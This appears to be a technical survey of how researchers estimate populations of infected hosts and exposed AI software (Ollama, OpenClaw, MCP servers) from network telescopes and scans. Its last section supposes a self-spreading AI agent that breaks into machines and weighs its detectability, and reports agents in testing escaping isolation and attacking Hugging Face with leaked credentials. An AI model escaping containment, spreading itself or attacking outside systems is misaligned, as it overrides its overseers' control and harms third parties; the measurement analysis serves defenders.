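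Kimwolf gets to television boxes through residential proxy networks, which sell customers the use of other people's home connections. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* describes the route:

1. A television box runs software that lets a proxy company send its customers' traffic through the box. Some boxes leave the factory with this software installed.
2. Kimwolf's operators send requests through the proxy network, but direct them at the box itself or at other devices in the home.
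3. If a device accepts Android maintenance commands without a password, the operators use them to install Kimwolf.

The requests travel through a connection that the box has already opened, so NAT does not block them, and no probes reach unused addresses.

Synthient, a security company, tracked Kimwolf partly through services that sold access to infected devices. It estimated that the botnet had more than 2 million devices, and saw about 12 million addresses a week. The CARDCount formula can check whether those figures are compatible. If each device keeps an address for *d* days, then

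2 million = 12 million × *d* / (*d* + 7)

which gives *d* = 1.4 days. That is plausible for home connections, but the result depends heavily on *d*. With daily reassignment, 12 million addresses would mean 1.5 million devices, and with reassignment every three days they would mean 3.6 million. Address sharing could raise either number.

Synthient's estimate is close to the 1.8 million devices that XLab estimated from its sinkhole, but the two companies may have been observing different parts of the botnet. Synthient named Vietnam first among the countries with the most infections, but Vietnam was not in XLab's top 15, the last of which had 1.39% of addresses. XLab's sinkhole did not cover every version of Kimwolf and may have missed one that was common in Vietnam. Comparing the companies' address lists for the same days would show how much they overlapped. If the overlap was small, the botnet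 was probably much larger than either estimate.

Other sources measured different things:

- **Attack logs.** A cloud provider counted 450,000 addresses in an attack on 23 November 2025. XLab confirmed that Kimwolf took part, but other botnets may have contributed, and Kimwolf need not have used all its bots.
- **Exposed devices.** Synthient found about 6 million vulnerable addresses in the pool of one proxy company, IPIDEA. These indicate how far Kimwolf could have spread, and do not count infections.
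- **DNS lookups.** Nearly 25% of the cloud customers of Infoblox, a DNS security company, had looked up Kimwolf domains. Each customer is an organisation with many devices, and a lookup could come from a proxy that Kimwolf was only probing.
- **Domain rankings.** One Kimwolf control domain briefly passed Google at the top of Cloudflare's popularity ranking, but bots that repeat their lookups constantly can push a domain up such a list without being especially numerous.

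Aisuru's size is harder to separate from Kimwolf's. XLab first observed Aisuru in August 2024, in an attack on the services distributing the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. Cloudflare later estimated its size at millions of devices. But XLab concluded that the same group ran both botnets and, from September to November 2025, used the same scripts to install them, often on the same devices. Adding the two botnets' sizes would count those devices twice. XLab also suspected that Kimwolf had carried out some of the attacks that Cloudflare attributed to Aisuru.

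On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized domains and servers that controlled Aisuru, Kimwolf and two lesser-known botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canadian and German police targeted the operators. The U.S. Justice Department said the four botnets had infected more than 3 million devices, but did not give a figure for each or explain how it had counted devices infected by more than one.

Seizing a control server does not remove malware from a television box. Before the operation, CyberScoop had reported that Kimwolf's operators quickly replaced lost infrastructure and could find new victims through another proxy service. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (June 2026) reported that the takedown had not improved the DDoS situation in Russia. But continued attacks do not mean that either botnet survived, because their customers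 could have hired another one.

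## Judging whether a population has shrunk or gone

When a count of infected hosts falls, owners may have cleaned their machines, or the machines may still be infected but no longer visible to whoever is counting. There are at least six possible explanations, each with its own test.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Owners repaired the hosts | Rescan a random sample of hosts that were infected before |
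| The malware is dormant | Read its code for dates and conditions, and check whether hosts everywhere stopped together |
| Providers filter the traffic | Compare networks, and look for the same hosts in a source that the filter does not affect |
| The signature changed | Rescan the same hosts with a different signature |
| The method of spread changed | Look for the same addresses on other ports or at a sinkhole |
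| The telescope failed or shrank | See whether unrelated traffic fell too, and compare only blocks monitored throughout |

Several of these can happen at once. A count of addresses can also fall because a provider moves its customers behind shared addresses or onto IPv6.

### Code-Red's programmed silence

The Code-Red worm was programmed to spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, attack the White House website from the 20th to the 28th, and do nothing for the rest of the month. On 19 July 2001, most infected hosts stopped probing in the hour before midnight UTC. Thousands of owners in different countries would not have repaired their machines in the same hour, so the timing alone suggested that the worm was dormant. Analysts who had read the code expected it to return on 1 August, and it did. By midnight that day, Moore and colleagues had recorded about 275,000 infected addresses,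 77% of July's total.

They also measured repair directly. Every day from 24 July to 28 August, they probed a new random sample of 10,000 of the 359,000 addresses infected on 19 July to see whether each web server had Microsoft's patch. Until the end of July, the number of patched machines grew by an average of only 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage of the worm's expected return. After the worm came back, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%.

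The return was so large because most of the hosts were unpatched. If 32% of the 359,000 had the patch, as in the survey, about 244,000 were still open to infection. The worm reached somewhat more addresses than that on 1 August, probably because it had stopped in July before finding every vulnerable host and some hosts changed address during the day.

Sampling error was small, at about 1.3 percentage points either way even if only half of the 10,000 answered. Failed connections were a bigger problem. At the domain t-dialin.net, 81% of attempts timed out and another 16% were refused. The owner might have switched off the web server, the provider might have blocked port 80, as some did, or the address might have passed to another customer. Machines protected by a disabled server or a blocked port would not be counted as patched, so the patched share may understate how many machines were safe.

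Patching also varied by country. On 14 August, 66% of the British machines and 60% of the American ones had the patch, but only 20% of the Korean and 13% of the Chinese machines did.

The survey did not count infections. Restarting a computer removed Code-Red from its memory but did not fix the flaw, and many machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch.

### Sudden drops

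In October 2023 attackers broke into tens of thousands of Cisco network devices and installed an implant, a hidden program that answered a particular web request. Researchers counted the devices that answered, and within days the count fell almost to zero. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers had started installing a new version on 20 October that answered only requests containing a certain header. The security company Fox-IT found another signature and used it to identify 37,890 devices that still had the implant, as Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Alter Implant on 30K Compromised Cisco IOS XE Devices* reported.

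Censys' *Cisco IOS XE* (2023) describes a separate test. The attackers had changed how the devices' web server handled any address containing a percent sign, so Censys requested such a page from 135,000 Cisco-like devices and checked whether they returned a generic error message instead of Cisco's own. On 25 October, 28,910 did, but Censys warned that the message might not be a reliable sign of compromise. The gap between 37,890 and 28,910 could therefore be due to the difference between the two signatures as easily as to any clean-up.

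Patch surveys can also fail on these devices. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2025), reports that attackers typically apply a temporary patch after breaking in, which hides the flaw, so a device that appears patched in a scan may be compromised. ASD estimated that more than 400 Australian devices had potentially been compromised since July 2025 and that more than 150 still were in late October, with the number rising and falling in between. ASD believes that attackers notice when an owner removes the implant and break in again, sometimes on devices whose owners ASD has already warned.

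In March 2009 Conficker's operators introduced a new version, Conficker C, which stopped probing port 445 and began contacting other infected hosts directly, on ports calculated from the destination address and the week. An analyst watching only port 445 would have lost sight of every host that switched. CAIDA could recognise the new packets because researchers at SRI had worked out how the ports were calculated. On 17 March nearly 3 million addresses sent such packets to the UCSD telescope.

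The telescope's settings complicated the comparison. Until 14 April 2009, its operators capped the traffic they recorded on port 445 and several other ports. When they lifted the cap, the recorded volume on port 445 doubled, which could have happened without new infections. The cap could also have hidden a real decline if enough probes remained to reach it.

Sometimes none of the tests finds a cause. On 9 March 2011 activity by Slammer, then eight years old, fell abruptly. Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?* (2011) reports that the number of its users' machines attacked each day went from more than 200,000 to about 15,000. Kaspersky considered three explanations:

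- **The earthquake in Japan.** Only about 150 of the attacked machines had been in Japan, far too few to matter.
- **Microsoft's monthly patches.** None of that month's patches concerned the database software that Slammer attacks, and its remaining hosts had ignored a patch since 2002.
- **Filtering by a large provider.** Attacks fell in China, Russia, Brazil, the United States and Spain, and no single provider operates in all of them.

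*Port 1434* (Shortt, 2011) reports the same drop on 9 and 10 March in DShield's firewall logs, so a fault in Kaspersky's system is unlikely. The infected population shrank much less than the attacks did. The number of attacking computers Kaspersky counted fell by 58%, from 711 on 8 March to 296 on 12 March, while the number of machines attacked fell by more than 90%. Slammer hosts probed at very different speeds, so the loss of a few fast ones could explain the difference.

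Slammer did not disappear either. Chindipha and Irwin (2017) expected its traffic to decline steadily at Rhodes University's telescopes in South Africa, but the number of packets rose between January 2014 and December 2016. Check Point also saw a surge in Slammer attacks in late 2016. Both sources measured traffic, which can rise without an increase in the number of infected hosts.

### Conficker's slow decline

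Conficker is the best-documented case of gradual clean-up. Defenders redirected its control domains to a sinkhole in early 2009 and its creators abandoned it, so later changes in the count mostly reflect what the owners of infected machines did. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) analysed the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014 and compared 62 countries.

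For each country, the researchers took the average number of addresses seen per hour, which limits double counting, and divided it by the number of broadband subscribers. An hourly count misses bots that are offline, but this does not affect the rate of decline if the missing share stays constant. They also had to remove periods when the sinkhole was down. Most bots made contact about once a day, so a sudden fall followed by a sudden return to the old level almost certainly meant a fault. They compared each week's worldwide count with the median of the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% of weeks that differed most.

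The researchers excluded India, where whole providers appeared to share addresses among customers, and Malaysia, where months of fluctuation in the count suggested nationwide filtering. They kept China despite a huge drop in its count in late 2010. They found hints that many users there had moved to IPv6, which the sinkhole could not observe.

In most countries infections peaked in 2010 or 2011 and then shrank by a nearly constant percentage each week:

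bots(*t*) = *H* × e^(−*γt*)

where *H* is the peak, *t* the number of weeks since the peak and *γ* the weekly rate of decline. The median *γ* was 0.009, which gives a fall of 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37%, a year. At that rate the number of bots halves in 77 weeks and takes almost five years to fall by 90%. The slowest countries managed about 23% a year and the fastest more than 50%, with Belarus at the top. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

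Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres that collected infection data, had providers notify their customers, and offered help with removal. Asghari and colleagues compared countries that had such programmes, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, with the rest. They found no significant difference in the rate of decline (p = 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large more than half the time).

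That result rules out a dramatic effect but not a modest one, since only a handful of countries had centres. Timing may also have obscured an effect, because staff at the German centre said much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the sinkhole's data to providers, who may have seen little reason to act on a botnet that nobody controlled. In the Netherlands, however, consumer providers' share of Conficker bots fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, so their customers cleaned up faster than other Dutch networks did.

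Much of Conficker's decline may have come from people replacing old computers. The worm could not infect Windows 7, and the share of computers running the vulnerable Windows XP and Vista was falling everywhere. In many countries, though, Conficker declined more slowly than those systems did, which suggests that owners of infected machines were less likely than average to upgrade.

### Mozi after its takedown

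Owners can constantly repair infected machines without reducing a botnet's total if it is still spreading. In late 2023 someone sent Mozi's bots an update that removed the malware, and many observers declared the botnet dead. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025, down from about 17,000 in 2022. Nobody appeared to be running the botnet, since the bots were circulating five old sets of instructions and the researchers saw no new ones.

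Individual infections were short, with a mean of 49 hours and a median of 10. If hosts stay infected for two days on average, a daily count of 12,500 implies about 4,100 new infections a day, by the formula for hosts ever infected. The true number is probably lower, because the researchers measured each infection from its first to its last appearance at a small telescope, which makes infections look shorter than they were.

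Mohammed and colleagues also saw the number of Brazilian addresses attacking the telescope drop on 19 March 2025, but the infected population may not have shrunk. Mozi's bots carry identifiers, so the researchers could calculate the number of bots per address in each country. The ratio stayed fairly steady elsewhere but spiked in Brazil at the start of these records, a few days after the drop. A provider that had just moved customers behind shared addresses would produce the same pattern.

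### Crackonosh

A large telescope can measure a real decline in an infected population, as with Crackonosh, malware that spreads through pirated games and mines cryptocurrency on infected computers. Every day at midnight UTC, each infected host calculates a new port number from the date and a built-in secret, then probes random IPv4 addresses on that port to find other infected hosts. Anyone who knows the calculation can pick out these packets with few false matches.

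Gao, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Hunting in the Dark*, tracked the botnet with a telescope of 41,636 /24 blocks, about 10.7 million addresses. The number of addresses seen per day fell from about 90,000 in October 2022 to 40,000 in January 2024 and 26,000 in February 2025. They took these figures to represent the whole botnet, although address reassignment can inflate a daily count. They also counted "always-on" addresses, which sent the telescope at least one packet in each of 144 five-minute intervals in a day. These fell from about 6,000 to 3,000 and then 1,600 over the same period. The two declines work out to 41% and 43% a year, slightly faster than Conficker's median.

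The researchers had picked out the always-on addresses in order to estimate how fast a host probes. If a telescope with *k* addresses receives *n* packets from a host in *t* seconds, the host's rate is

*s* = (*n*/*t*) × 2^32 / *k*

The calculation requires a host that is on for the whole period, because time spent switched off would make the host look slower than it is. The packet counts clustered around two peaks, at about 1,370 and 2,508, which Gao and colleagues converted to 12.4 and 22.7 probes per second. The lower rate is close to the 10 per second that the security company Avast had found by analysing the program. The researchers thought the higher peak probably came from pairs of infected computers sharing a home router. Requiring the host to be always on would favour such pairs, because their shared address passes if either computer is on.

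The explanation depends on the length of *t*. If *t* is 24 hours, those packet counts give only 6.4 and 11.7 probes per second, so the upper peak would match a single host. The published rates are consistent with counts covering 12 hours, which is also the length of 144 five-minute intervals.

Whatever the exact rates, the peaks stayed in nearly the same place from 2022 to 2025. If the telescope had lost half of its addresses, or if a new version of Crackonosh had probed half as fast, the packet counts would have halved and the peaks would have moved. Both explanations are therefore unlikely, and the best one is that fewer hosts were active.

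Someone relying on a small telescope could easily have concluded that Crackonosh had vanished. The researchers also monitored a /22, which has 1,024 addresses. In September 2022, Crackonosh's port usually attracted more sources there than any other port. By 2025 it often ranked below twentieth and was hard to pick out from unrelated scans, although the larger telescope was still recording 26,000 addresses a day.

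### What silence proves

If a telescope receives no packets with a worm's signature, the detection formula gives an upper limit on how many probes infected hosts could have sent. The chance that *M* random probes sent worldwide all miss the telescope is (1 − *p*)^*M*, which falls to 5% when *M* is about 3/*p*. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the hosts sent no more than about 3/*p* probes.

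UCSD's telescope has 10.9 million addresses, so *p* is about 0.0025 and the limit is roughly 1,200 probes. For a /16, the limit is about 197,000 probes. A single matching packet would raise each limit by more than half, to 4.7/*p*.

A host that sends *r* probes per second for *T* seconds contributes *rT* of them, so

number of hosts ≤ 3 / (*prT*)

The table gives the limit for several probing rates. A zero means that the limit is below one host.

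| Each host sends | UCSD silent for an hour | UCSD silent for a day | A /16 silent for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 probes per second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 probe per minute | 20 | 0 | 140 |
| 1 probe per hour | 1,200 | 50 | 8,200 |
| 1 probe per day | 29,000 | 1,200 | 197,000 |

A day without probes at the UCSD telescope is strong evidence that a fast worm is gone, but if each infected host probes only once a day, more than a thousand could still be infected.

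*T* has to be the time hosts actually spend probing. A Crackonosh host that sends 10 probes per second all day has a 19% chance of reaching a /22. The small telescope recorded only about 2,100 Crackonosh addresses a day in September 2022, around 2% of the 90,000 the large one recorded the following month. This suggests the average address probed for less than three hours a day. If so, a limit based on 24 hours would be eight or nine times too low.

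The limit also requires a signature that other traffic does not match. Before Conficker appeared, 1,000 to 2,000 addresses an hour were already probing port 445 at UCSD, so a count based on the port alone could not have reached zero even if every infected machine had been cleaned. The telescope must also have been working, which its operators can confirm by checking that other traffic was still arriving.

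An empty telescope record puts no upper limit on the number of infected hosts whose packets never reach the telescope. For these hosts *p* is zero, so the chance of silence is (1 − 0)^*M* = 1 whatever the value of *M*, and a million of them would leave the same empty record as none. They include bots that contact only their controller, bots that work through a target list that omits the telescope's addresses, and hosts whose provider blocks their probes.

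Even a worm known for random probing can have many infected hosts that a telescope doesn't see. Of the 1.51 million addresses that contacted Conficker's sinkhole on 25 January 2009, CAIDA found that only 580,722 (38%) also probed port 445 at the UCSD telescope that day. Some of the rest may have been web proxies or curious visitors, but infected hosts behind a filter on port 445 could still reach the sinkhole through ordinary web traffic.

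## Counting AI software that answers on the public internet

Programs that run AI models and agents do not normally probe random addresses, so a network telescope records nothing from them. Some copies accept connections from the public internet, and an active scan can find those. Security companies have used scans to count exposed copies of two such programs, Ollama and OpenClaw. For each program, the highest published total is more than 25 times the lowest.

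### Ollama

Ollama is a free program for running AI models on one's own machine. It listens on port 11434 and by default accepts connections only from that machine. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it requires no password. Anyone who finds an open copy can list its models and try to use them at the owner's expense.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts, collected jointly with Censys over 293 days. The scanners saw 36% of the hosts only once, and those hosts accounted for less than 1% of the observations. Another 13%, about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations.

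The total works out to

7,230,000 / 293 ≈ 24,700 observations a day

If the scanners observed every online host exactly once a day, this would be the number of Ollama hosts online on an average day, about a seventh of the headline figure. The 23,000 persistent hosts provide a rough check on that assumption. They averaged about 241 observations each, so at one a day they would have been reachable 82% of the time. This is plausible, since SentinelLABS reports 87% uptime for a group of 5,000 especially capable hosts. But Censys rechecks known services at least daily, so it may observe a host more than once a day. At two observations a day, the average population would be only about 12,300.

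Treating the average as a number of machines also assumes one machine per address. Address reassignment over the 293 days could have greatly inflated the count of 175,108. By one classification, 56% of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, so some of the hosts seen only once may have been the same home computers under new addresses.

Decoys also complicate the count. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a one-day count of 21,100 hosts in September 2025, close to the SentinelLABS average. More than half were in one Amazon network, where over 70% of the hosts offered 49 or more services. At Hetzner, the next largest provider, no host offered more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were decoys and excluded every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

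If decoys were equally common in the SentinelLABS data, an average day would have had about 12,400 real hosts. SentinelLABS does not mention filtering out decoys. But it attributed only 32% of its hosts to the largest cloud companies, so its data may have contained fewer decoys, or the many short-lived hosts may have lowered their share.

In May 2026 the security company Cyera announced a flaw that lets attackers read parts of an Ollama server's memory. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) put the number of internet-facing servers at about 300,000, but the advisory's summary does not give the period the count covers, the signature used to identify servers, or any filter applied.

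Cyera's figure is hard to accept as a live count. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that Shodan listed nearly 20,000 exposed instances in September 2026, about one-fifteenth of Cyera's figure. If both were live counts, exposure would have had to fall by more than 90% in four months. Shodan searches only its own list of ports, but that cannot explain the gap, because Censys had found just over a quarter of instances away from the default port. Cyera may have used a cumulative total or a looser signature.

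Elzer and colleagues also cite a study by Xu and colleagues that found a total of 152,137 endpoints over 362 days. SentinelLABS and Censys found more in 293 days, but the totals alone are not enough to tell whether the difference comes from the scanning, the filtering or the dates.

Asking a model a question is a stricter test than reading a banner. Censys sent two questions to each of its 10,600 instances, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Timeouts probably account for some of the failures.

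Even a server that answers may not be running a model. Elzer and colleagues built a decoy that imitates Ollama without running a model. It returns a plausible list of models and takes about as long to reply as a real server. The more elaborate of its two versions can also repeat a phrase on request and do simple arithmetic. Between June and September 2026, four copies of the decoy received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, including more than 31,000 arithmetic questions. Some visitors used a better test and asked the decoy to reverse a random string of letters, which its rules did not cover.

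### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people install on their own computer or a rented server and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can read and send e-mail, run commands and use other online services. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. Its gateway, the part that accepts connections, uses port 18789 and serves a control page with the program's name in the title.

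Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports that exposed OpenClaw instances grew that week from about 1,000 to 21,639 by 31 January. The threat-hunting company Hunt.io published a count of 17,590 on 3 February in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026). Cruz's article for the security company Bitsight, *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 over the 13 days to 8 February.

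Later counts were larger. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 instances in the first 24 hours of scanning, and the company's live dashboard soon showed 135,000. In March another public dashboard listed more than 250,000. On 31 March the security blog CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, reported 63,070 from its own search of Censys data.

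| Count | Signature | Ports | Dead entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys, 21,639 | Page title, two of the three names | All that Censys scans | Deleted 72 hours after a check fails |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, 17,590 | Page title, all three names | All that Hunt.io scans | Unclear |
| Cruz, over 30,000 | Purpose-built probe | 18789 only | Kept for all 13 days |
| SecurityScorecard, 40,000 rising to 135,000 | Page icon, certificate names and domain names | Unclear | Unclear |
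| Public dashboard, over 250,000 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| CyberDesserts, 63,070 | Censys's product label | 18789 and 18791 to 18793 | Only records scanned since 30 March |

The number of instances found depends heavily on which ports are searched. Of the instances Hunt.io found by page title, only 47% were on port 18789. Another 30% were on port 80 and 19% on port 443, largely because owners had put an ordinary web server in front of OpenClaw to relay requests. The choice of signature had less effect on the count. When Hunt.io searched only ports 18789 and 18791, signatures based on response headers, page contents and file names found between 6,801 and 8,260 instances, compared with 8,258 by title on port 18789.

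Bitsight's scan of port 18789 therefore probably missed about half of the instances online. However, its total is cumulative, so it can include instances that were no longer online. Bitsight had started with a general scanner that covers hundreds of ports and takes much longer to finish a sweep. On 27 January that scanner found about 350 instances, which Cruz explains were only the ones it happened to reach that day.

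Censys searched for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control" but not "OpenClaw Control". It cannot have missed many instances this way, because the new name was one day old and made up only 8.8% of Hunt.io's matches a few days later. The search also combined records of hosts with records of named websites, so it may have counted an instance twice if it answered under both its address and a domain name. These differences do not fully explain why Hunt.io found 4,000 fewer instances shortly afterwards, when the number was probably still rising.

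### The dashboards

SecurityScorecard's figure is higher partly because it counts instances. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), an outside review, lists 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the same number of addresses on 9 February. One OpenClaw gateway that answers on several ports could count as several instances.

The signatures may also have been broader. The reviewer confirmed two of the three page icons against OpenClaw's own code. But SecurityScorecard also searched for 284 patterns in certificate names and 416 associated domains, and a site can have "clawdbot" in its name without running the program.

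The rise to 135,000 is harder to explain. That figure comes from The Register's *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, and the security company Penligent cites a later report of more than 220,000. SecurityScorecard attributes the growth to new users. But the count on a dashboard that adds instances every 15 minutes and rarely deletes any would also keep growing, even if the number online stayed the same. Defenders Initiative's *OpenClaw fka ClawdBot Moltbot* expresses doubt that the dashboard correctly describes what it tracks.

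The same uncertainty applies to the other dashboard. *250,000 AI Agent Instances Exposed on the Internet* (2026) reports a quarter-million entries in March, and fanweixiao later recorded 605,904 in *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*. Each entry has a field for activity state, according to AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, which suggests that the list may keep instances that no longer answer.

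Simple arithmetic shows that old entries could account for the gap between the dashboard and the Censys data. Suppose that 63,000 instances are online at any time and that 3,100 new ones replace old ones each day, so that each lasts about 20 days. A list that deletes nothing will then reach

63,000 + 60 × 3,100 = 249,000

after 60 days. Rescanning 400 random entries would show what share of the list is live to within about five percentage points. Outsiders cannot do this, because the dashboard masks the addresses.

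The counts still differed widely at the end of March. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, repeats a figure of more than 500,000 internet-facing instances from "live checks" late that month. That is eight times what CyberDesserts found, so the two figures cannot both be live counts of the same thing.

### Did OpenClaw's exposure fall?

CyberDesserts compared its count of 63,070 instances with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% in six weeks, as owners responded to security warnings. Its count is the best documented of the large ones, since it published the query and used only records from the previous two days. But the query covered only four ports, and 63,005 of the matches were on port 18789. If that port still accounted for 47% of all instances, as in Hunt.io's data, the total across all ports would have been about 133,000, and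 exposure would have barely fallen.

The number of OpenClaw instances appears to have grown since the most similar earlier count. Censys data yielded 21,639 instances on 31 January and three times as many on 31 March, even though the second search covered fewer ports. The signature had also changed, so the true growth could be larger or smaller. The March search appears to be the latest OpenClaw count with a published query, so the trend from then to autumn 2026 is unknown.

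### Model Context Protocol servers

Agents often connect to external data and tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server offers connected agents tools such as database searches or system commands. Many MCP servers run as local programs that only the user's machine can reach, so scans cannot find them. Others run as web services, but MCP has no standard port for scanners to check.

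In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much a count depends on confirming each match. They collected 28,715 candidates from the search engines Shodan and FOFA and sent each one the opening message of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Only 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers examined 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

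The 7,973 still included duplicates. The team studied a group of 1,118 more closely and removed 387 as duplicates, for example because a domain name and an IP address led to the same server. If the full list had the same share of duplicates, it contained about 5,200 distinct servers.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) gives a higher count of 12,520 services at 8,758 addresses on 28 April. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, cites a Censys figure of more than 21,000 for May. The number may have grown by two-thirds within weeks, or the second figure may be based on a broader definition.

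Padilla searched eleven sources in July, including certificate records and software directories, and confirmed 640 servers over four rounds. Of the 464 that answered on 21 July, 193 did not answer three days later. Padilla attributes this to short-lived projects on shared hosting, though a temporary failure would look the same in a single check.

These rounds also illustrate how capture-recapture can fail. The second of the two had 296 servers, 271 of which had also appeared in the first, so the formula gives

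464 × 296 / 271 ≈ 507

That is fewer than the 640 servers Padilla confirmed in total and a small fraction of Censys's count. Both rounds used the same eleven sources, so they tended to miss the same servers.

Shared hosting causes another undercount. Many sites can share one address, and the hosting company uses the name in each request to choose between them. A scanner that has only the address cannot request the right site.

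### What an exposed instance shows

All of these totals count software that anyone on the internet can reach. An MCP server provides a set of tools, and many agents can use the same server. Ollama runs models, which do nothing until someone sends a prompt. Some of these models support "tool calling", which means they can output a request to use a tool, but whoever sends the prompt has to supply the tools and carry out the request. SentinelLABS found that 48% of its Ollama hosts advertised this feature and took it as a sign of systems built to act, but a host with tool calling could be running an agent or a hobbyist's chatbot.

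OpenClaw's control page looks the same whether the agent is handling e-mail all day or has had no instructions for a month. The page also doesn't show whether anyone is still responsible for the agent. A copy that its owner has forgotten on a rented server looks just like one in daily use, and so would an agent with no owner. Scans usually identify only the network an address belongs to, and SentinelLABS could not classify even the networks of 16% to 19% of its Ollama hosts.

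An exposed instance has not necessarily been compromised. Most of the OpenClaw instances that Censys found required a secret token for access. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 of its first 40,214 instances as open to a known flaw and linked 549 to earlier breaches, but neither number measures how many machines attackers had taken over. Hunt.io called all of its roughly 17,500 instances vulnerable, although a page title does not show whether the owner has installed the patch.

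Decoys make these counts too high by an unknown amount. Cruz quotes someone who set up a decoy on port 18789 and received the first probes within minutes, so imitation OpenClaw gateways do exist. Censys's Ollama count fell by half when it excluded hosts with dozens of services, but none of the published OpenClaw queries applies this test for decoys.

Hidden installations have the opposite effect and could be far more numerous. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from its own machine. Owners can reach it from elsewhere through an encrypted SSH connection, a private network such as Tailscale, or a relay run by Cloudflare, all of which work with OpenClaw's own port closed to the internet. The agent can still browse the web, send messages and call AI models because it opens those connections itself. If an owner closes the port after a security warning, scans no longer find the instance,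 but the agent keeps working.

Nobody has measured what share of installations is hidden in this way, and Censys found no authoritative figures for the number behind Cloudflare's relays. In early February the project had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users star projects they like, and Steinberger reported two million visitors in one week. Neither number measures installations, so the total can't be reliably estimated from the instances that scans detect.

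## Whether sampling could count AI agents on rented or compromised machines

Scans miss agents that only make outgoing connections, so counting those agents requires sampling some other behaviour. The worm studies show what properties that behaviour would need.

### What the worm counts relied on

Researchers could estimate the size of outbreaks such as Code-Red and Mirai because four conditions held, at least roughly:

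- **Exposure.** Infected hosts sent probes to random addresses, so each had a calculable chance of reaching a telescope. For active scans, the equivalent is a service that answers.
- **Signature.** Some feature of the packets or replies separated infected hosts from others, and it stayed the same for weeks or months.
- **Rate.** Analysts could measure how fast a host probed, and so correct for hosts they had not yet seen.
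- **Address link.** Over a short enough period, one address stood for roughly one host.

How many of these conditions an agent meets depends on how it runs. The table compares three cases. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

| Condition | Agent that spreads by random probing | Agent on a rented server that calls a hosted model | Agent that runs downloaded weights |
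|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Yes | No | No |
| Signature | Only if its scanning program has one | Visible to the model provider, hardly to others | None known |
| Rate | Varies with the task | Known to the model provider | Unknown |
| Address link | As for a worm | Good while the rental lasts | Poor behind a shared address |

### An agent that probes at random

Suppose that an agent breaks into machines, installs itself on them and looks for more by trying random addresses. The detection formula then applies as it would to any worm. If the model decides on every probe itself, it might manage one every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. The UCSD telescope monitors about 0.254% of all addresses, so its chance of receiving at least one of those probes is

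1 − (1 − 0.00254)^360 ≈ 60%

UCSD's telescope has an almost 100% chance of detecting the agent within a day. SURF's much smaller telescope has a 0.6% chance within an hour and a 12% chance within a day. If the agent instead starts a scanning program that sends 1,000 probes per second, UCSD's telescope has a 95% chance of detecting it in just over a second, and SURF's has the same chance in about three minutes.

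Because these rates differ, a total would be hard to estimate. If 1,000 hosts probed at the slow rate and 1,000 at the fast one, SURF would record all the fast ones in a day but only about 125 of the slow ones. The usual correction for unseen hosts assumes that all hosts probe at the same rate, and an agent might switch between the two methods from one task to the next.

Analysts would also have trouble telling from telescope data that the sender was an agent. The form of a SYN depends on the scanning program, so an agent that runs ZMap sends the same packets as a researcher who does. If every copy of an agent used the same unusual scanner, analysts could count the hosts as they counted Mirai's. But an agent can write new programs as it goes. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect attacking agents to vary their behaviour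 so much that their signatures will be harder to establish and shorter-lived than those of conventional attacks. This is a forecast, since they also say that almost nothing is known about such agents' signatures.

Agents also have less reason than a worm to probe at random, because they can look for promising targets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got in partly by using login credentials that users had accidentally made public. A monitoring tool had flagged a port sweep by agents two weeks earlier, but the sweep took place inside OpenAI's research network, where no outside telescope could have recorded it.

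### Agents that make only outgoing connections

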